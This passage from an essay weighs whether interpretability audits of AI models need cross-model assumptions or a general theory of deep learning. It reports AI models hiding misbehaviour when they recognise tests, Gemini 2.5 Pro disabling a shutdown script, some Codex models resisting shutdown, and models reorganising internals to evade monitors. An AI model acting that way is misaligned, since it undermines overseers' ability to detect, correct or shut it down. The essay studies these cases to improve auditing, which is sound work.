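- An audit needs assumptions that hold across models.
- An audit needs a worked-out theory that explains why such assumptions hold.

### What each claim requires

Audits need some assumptions because they use instruments, and an instrument's readings are evidence only if certain other things are true. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it gives no reason to study networks other than the one being audited. For example, the auditor of the coding model assumed that latent 4,112 matched the model's representation of tests, which is an assumption about one unit in one model.

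Every audit relies on some assumption, but this does not show that all audits share a theory. Different audits may rely on different assumptions, just as everyone has a mother, but not the same one.

The claim that an audit needs assumptions that hold across models depends on two more premises. The verdict must rest on an assumption that the auditor can't test on the audited model, and all the support for that assumption must come from other models. Both premises are true of the coding model's clean result, but often not of a positive finding that the auditor has confirmed with an intervention.

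The demand for a worked-out theory also depends on the disputed premise that an assumption's success on other models, however long the record, can't justify trusting it in the next model unless somebody can explain that success.

### Records and laws

A search method's record of success can give some assurance on its own. If researchers try a search on *n* models that are known to represent tests, and it finds the representation every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) of such models. For 20 models that is 14 per cent, and for 300 it is 1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the models are independent samples from one population and that the next model belongs to that population. Models from one company share data and training methods, so 20 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller independent sample, and, as Trott complained,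 researchers can seldom say which population they mean.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count an appeal to general laws among the virtues of a good explanation, and find that interpretability methods mostly neglect it. They contrast the statement that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Both statements may hold without exception, but only the one about gases supports a conclusion about a new case, since a newly elected board member could have plenty of hair.

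"Language models represent refusal as a direction" could be like either statement. The models that researchers have examined are similar in design, data and training, and any of these similarities might explain why the claim has held for them. If somebody knew which one did, an auditor could check whether a new model shared it. This is the best argument for wanting an explanation, since a record of success doesn't show where the claim will stop holding.

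Still, people can often tell a law from a coincidence before they can explain it. Around 1800, chemists varied the gas and the temperature and found that different gases expand by nearly the same proportion when heated, decades before physicists had a satisfactory account of gases as moving molecules. Interpretability researchers can vary architecture, data and training in the same way, so the disputed premise is too strong.

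### Judging methods by results

Some of the researchers who now rely least on theory used to base their work on it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the researchers couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. They learned more from practical tests, including comparisons with ordinary probes, in which the autoencoders' latents mostly did worse than the team had predicted.

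They now recommend judging any method by its results on a *proxy task*, which has an objective outcome and stands in for a goal that researchers can't yet study. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and they didn't need to know whether features in general are directions.

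They did need to know something about this vector, though. The Google DeepMind team mentions in a note that it might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened, but the 8 per cent figure would be the same in either case.

A more general objection concerns the step from the proxy to the goal. The team accepts that researchers can rarely study the goal itself, since it usually involves future models that will differ from today's. Researchers who use a proxy task therefore have to infer that what works on this task, in this model, will work on another task in another model. Repeated success on the same task can't establish that. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark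 full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception.

One of the team's own findings did not fully generalize to other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, where it had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change. The explanation may well be right about Gemini, and the researchers reached it without a theory of representation, but an auditor could not have assumed that it applied to another company's model.

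The team's answer is to keep checking whether a proxy still tracks the goal, and to prefer natural behaviour in current models to the quirks of tiny or specially built ones. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models. Another note describes networks as a mix of some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that researchers can ignore or put limits on.

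These beliefs are reasonable assumptions that apply across models. The pragmatic position is therefore a good argument against waiting for a worked-out theory, but it does not support treating each model entirely by itself. The belief about legible structure is also a better guide for explaining misbehaviour that somebody has already seen than for finding unseen faults, which might be in the messy tail.

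A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, so a field that wants results within ten years may never make such discoveries. This is a serious worry about whether anyone will find a general theory, but it doesn't show that an audit needs one.

### What a theory of learning would add

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Jamie Simon and colleagues make the case for explanation. They think a mathematical account of how training shapes networks is beginning to emerge, and they call it *learning mechanics*, on the model of mechanics in physics. One of its jobs would be to examine four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make without stating them. The audit of the coding model relied on all four:

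| Assumption | What it claims | What the auditor took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representability | Features correspond to directions | A latent's direction could match the model's representation of tests |
| Locality | Features and circuits sit in particular parts of a network | One layer and one token position were enough |
| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters on only a few inputs | A few dozen latents could describe each activation |
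| Compositionality | Complex computations are built from simpler modules | Removing one latent would leave the rest working normally |

Simon and colleagues want the theory to show when these assumptions hold and, where possible, to derive them from the training process and the statistics of the data. An auditor could then check whether a new model meets the conditions.

Theorists have already done something like this for the learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights. In networks set up in the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. Theorists wrote the rate as

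η = η₀ × width^*c*

and asked which exponents, for this and other settings, would let a network go on learning features as its width grew towards infinity. Under the rules they found, the best η₀ stays almost constant, so engineers can tune a cheap small model and reuse the value in an expensive large one. The theory showed them how to make a result carry over from one model to another, which no record of old learning rates would have done. Yet Simon and colleagues point out that the method works better than the theory can fully explain, since the proofs concern infinite width and real networks are far from it. Engineers use it anyway.

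Auditors would like a comparable rule for features, but nobody has one yet. One possible rule is that a model of a given width will store a feature as a direction if the feature is common enough in the training data and improves the model's predictions enough. Such a rule would have to explain findings like Merullo and colleagues' correlation between the frequency of facts and the linearity of factual relations.

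### Averages and meanings

There are reasons to doubt that learning mechanics will supply a general theory for audits. It mainly describes coarse totals and averages, such as a model's overall error, and its supporters prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst. An audit examines particular features, which may be rare. Even if a law correctly predicted that 99.9 per cent of a model's features are directions, a model with 30 million features would still have 30,000 that an auditor's linear tools might miss.

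Simon and colleagues also expect the theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of ordinary ones. A model with a planted objective is arguably a special case. If so, the theory would be least reliable for the models that auditors practise on.

Meaning looks like an even bigger obstacle. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. They point out that it is very hard to write a function that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory of training won't identify the direction for "this is a safety test" either.

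But the assumptions in the table are about form. A sound engineer can work out which frequencies a microphone will miss without knowing what people will say into it. Similarly, a theorem could show that a linear probe will always detect features of a certain kind, whatever they are about, though the auditor would still have to find out what each one means. So the theory can help with linearity or sparsity even though it does not cover meaning, and its focus on averages is the more serious limitation.

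Such a theorem requires a definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list among their open problems. Another is to say in what sense separately trained models learn similar representations. A precise answer would give researchers confidence that a theory developed for one model applies to others, but for now the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Simon and colleagues, who hope AI will help, expect progress of this kind to take about a decade, during which companies will still have to make decisions about releases.

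### Work on concepts

Some of what auditors lack is conceptual rather than mathematical. Williams and colleagues argue that the field's concepts need philosophical work, and they can point to cases where such work changed an experiment. Researchers had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one team described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, found that the probes generalised badly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the states to see whether the outputs changed as they should, an improvement that didn't require a general theory of networks.

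Williams and colleagues also imagine three circuits that an auditor might label deceptive. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third sends users who describe chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. All three withhold information the model has. Even an auditor who understood each mechanism perfectly would still have to decide which ones were faults, and no theory of learning could settle that.

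Williams and colleagues' most far-reaching criticism is of the idea that each network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules without asking which is the real one. Williams and colleagues suggest judging decompositions by how well they support prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a given purpose. On this view, it may not be a defect when a latent for base64 splits into several in a larger dictionary. They use the same point to answer the charge that the search for mechanisms is reductionist, which they attribute to Hendrycks and Hiscott's AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Mechanisms exist at many levels, so looking for them doesn't commit anyone to thinking that only the smallest parts matter.

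If Williams and colleagues are right, there is less for a general theory to do, because it needn't identify the one correct set of features. Some dictionaries would still fail by their standard. For example, a "starts with L" latent that doesn't activate on "lion" leads to wrong predictions about the effect of removing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree about uniqueness, arguing that a network contains a single underlying explanation of its behaviour on a given set of inputs, and that a faithful account has to match it stage by stage.

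### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are unusually open about another assumption, which they call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. Its strong form says that humans can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and its weak form says that they can understand most of it. The principle could be false because a model may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with good explanations and enough effort, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, might be beyond human understanding. They give no argument for either form of the principle and invite others to prove or refute them. They do argue that interpretability is intractable unless some version holds.

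A project's need for a claim to be true is not evidence for the claim. It can be a good reason to act as if the claim were true when being wrong would do little harm. That is often the case for a researcher deciding what to study, but usually not for an auditor, because someone will release a model based on the auditor's verdict.

The weak principle is also a poor fit for audits. It is too weak to support a clean result, since "most" leaves room for one alien concept that controls the dangerous behaviour, yet it is stronger than a positive finding requires. An auditor who discovers that a certain direction makes a model write careless code needs to understand only that effect, however strange the rest of the model may be. Even a latent that nobody could label would give the company enough reason to delay the release if it turned out to switch off the model's refusals. "Intractable" may be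 a fair description of understanding whole networks, but it overstates the difficulty of auditing them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for a proof that some intelligences are universal explainers, able to understand any other intelligence of their class, much as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Such a proof would be remarkable, but the principle allows people as much time as they need, along with memory aids and other tools, while an auditor has perhaps a few weeks.

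### When the structure changes

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a series of posts on LessWrong, criticises the whole approach of explaining AI systems by breaking them into causal parts. According to the series, this approach assumes that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's techniques to keep finding it, and that people can reliably judge safety from that structure.

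Architectures have already changed in ways that test the assumption of stability. Some newer language models use a design called Mamba, which updates a running state instead of comparing tokens through attention. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter the tools made for transformers to work on it. The record built up on transformers didn't carry over by itself, though knowing how the two designs are mathematically related let researchers adapt their methods. For that they needed to explain one specific correspondence, which is far less than a general theory.

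A change outside the network can matter as much. Suppose an auditor has an excellent probe for goals, and the company then puts the model into an agent system that keeps its plans in an external file. The probe may find nothing, because the goal is no longer stored in the model. A complete theory of neural networks wouldn't fix this, since the auditor has examined only part of the system.

The series also describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a chip that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the circuit were not connected to the path from input to output, but the circuit needed them because they influenced their neighbours electromagnetically. An auditor working from the circuit diagram would have dismissed those parts, but removing them and testing the chip would have shown that they mattered, without any theory of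 evolved circuits. For parts that an auditor can remove and test, a surprising mechanism is therefore as much a reason for more experiments as for more theory.

The most troubling scenario is a model that rearranges its internal processing so that monitors no longer detect it. The series cites experiments by Luke Bailey that provide limited evidence of this, though in a contrived setting. A record of past success would not show that monitors work on such a model, because the record comes from models that were not evading anything. A theory might help if it could prove that some forms of concealment were impossible or would reduce the model's ability too much. A theory that only describes the usual results of ordinary training would not be enough.

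### Anatomy without a theory of life

Simon and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability the biology of deep learning and their own subject its physics. The comparison seems to favour auditing networks without waiting for a general theory, because anatomists and microscopists learned a great deal before anyone had a general theory of life. In 1628, William Harvey argued that blood circulates. He estimated that the heart pumps out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains, so the same blood must keep coming back. He couldn't see how it got from the arteries to the veins. Marcello Malpighi saw the connecting vessels through a microscope in 1661, about two centuries before cell theory and Darwin.

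The comparison holds well for discoveries like Harvey's and Malpighi's. Both men relied on assumptions, but they could check them on the bodies they studied, much as an auditor can confirm that a direction controls a behaviour.

It holds less well when a finding from one case is applied to another. The Greek physician Galen described a network of fine blood vessels at the base of the human brain. He had seen it in oxen and other animals, but humans don't have it. Physicians accepted his description for more than a thousand years, until Renaissance anatomists examined human bodies and rejected it. An auditor who generalises from a model organism similarly risks attributing to other networks a mechanism they don't have.

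Anatomists could correct Galen because they had many human bodies to dissect, and human bodies are very similar. Doctors have examined enough people to know that about one in ten thousand has internal organs in mirror image. There are far fewer advanced AI models, and each generation differs from the last. Evolution later explained why a human body is a better guide to other human bodies than an ox is. Simon and colleagues hope that an account of training will provide a similar explanation for networks, and they quote the saying that "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution".

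Biology also offers a warning about finding nothing. In 1898, the Dutch microbiologist Martinus Beijerinck pressed the sap of diseased tobacco plants through a porcelain filter fine enough to stop bacteria. The filtered sap still infected healthy plants, but nobody could see any germ in it. The physicist Ernst Abbe had already explained in 1873 why a microscope might fail in such a case. The smallest detail that a light microscope can separate is about

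*d* = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 550 nanometres and a very good lens with an aperture of 1.4, *d* is about 196 nanometres. The tobacco virus is a rod about 18 nanometres thick, and nobody saw it until 1939, with an electron microscope.

Biologists needed a theory of the microscope, not a theory of life, to know that seeing nothing on a slide proved little. Abbe could calculate the microscope's resolution limit without knowing what was on the slide, because light obeys the same laws whatever it passes through. Auditors have some similar results, such as the threshold below which a sparse autoencoder misses a feature. But that threshold applies only to features that are directions, so auditors can't calculate what the autoencoder will miss without assuming something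 about how the network stores what they are looking for.
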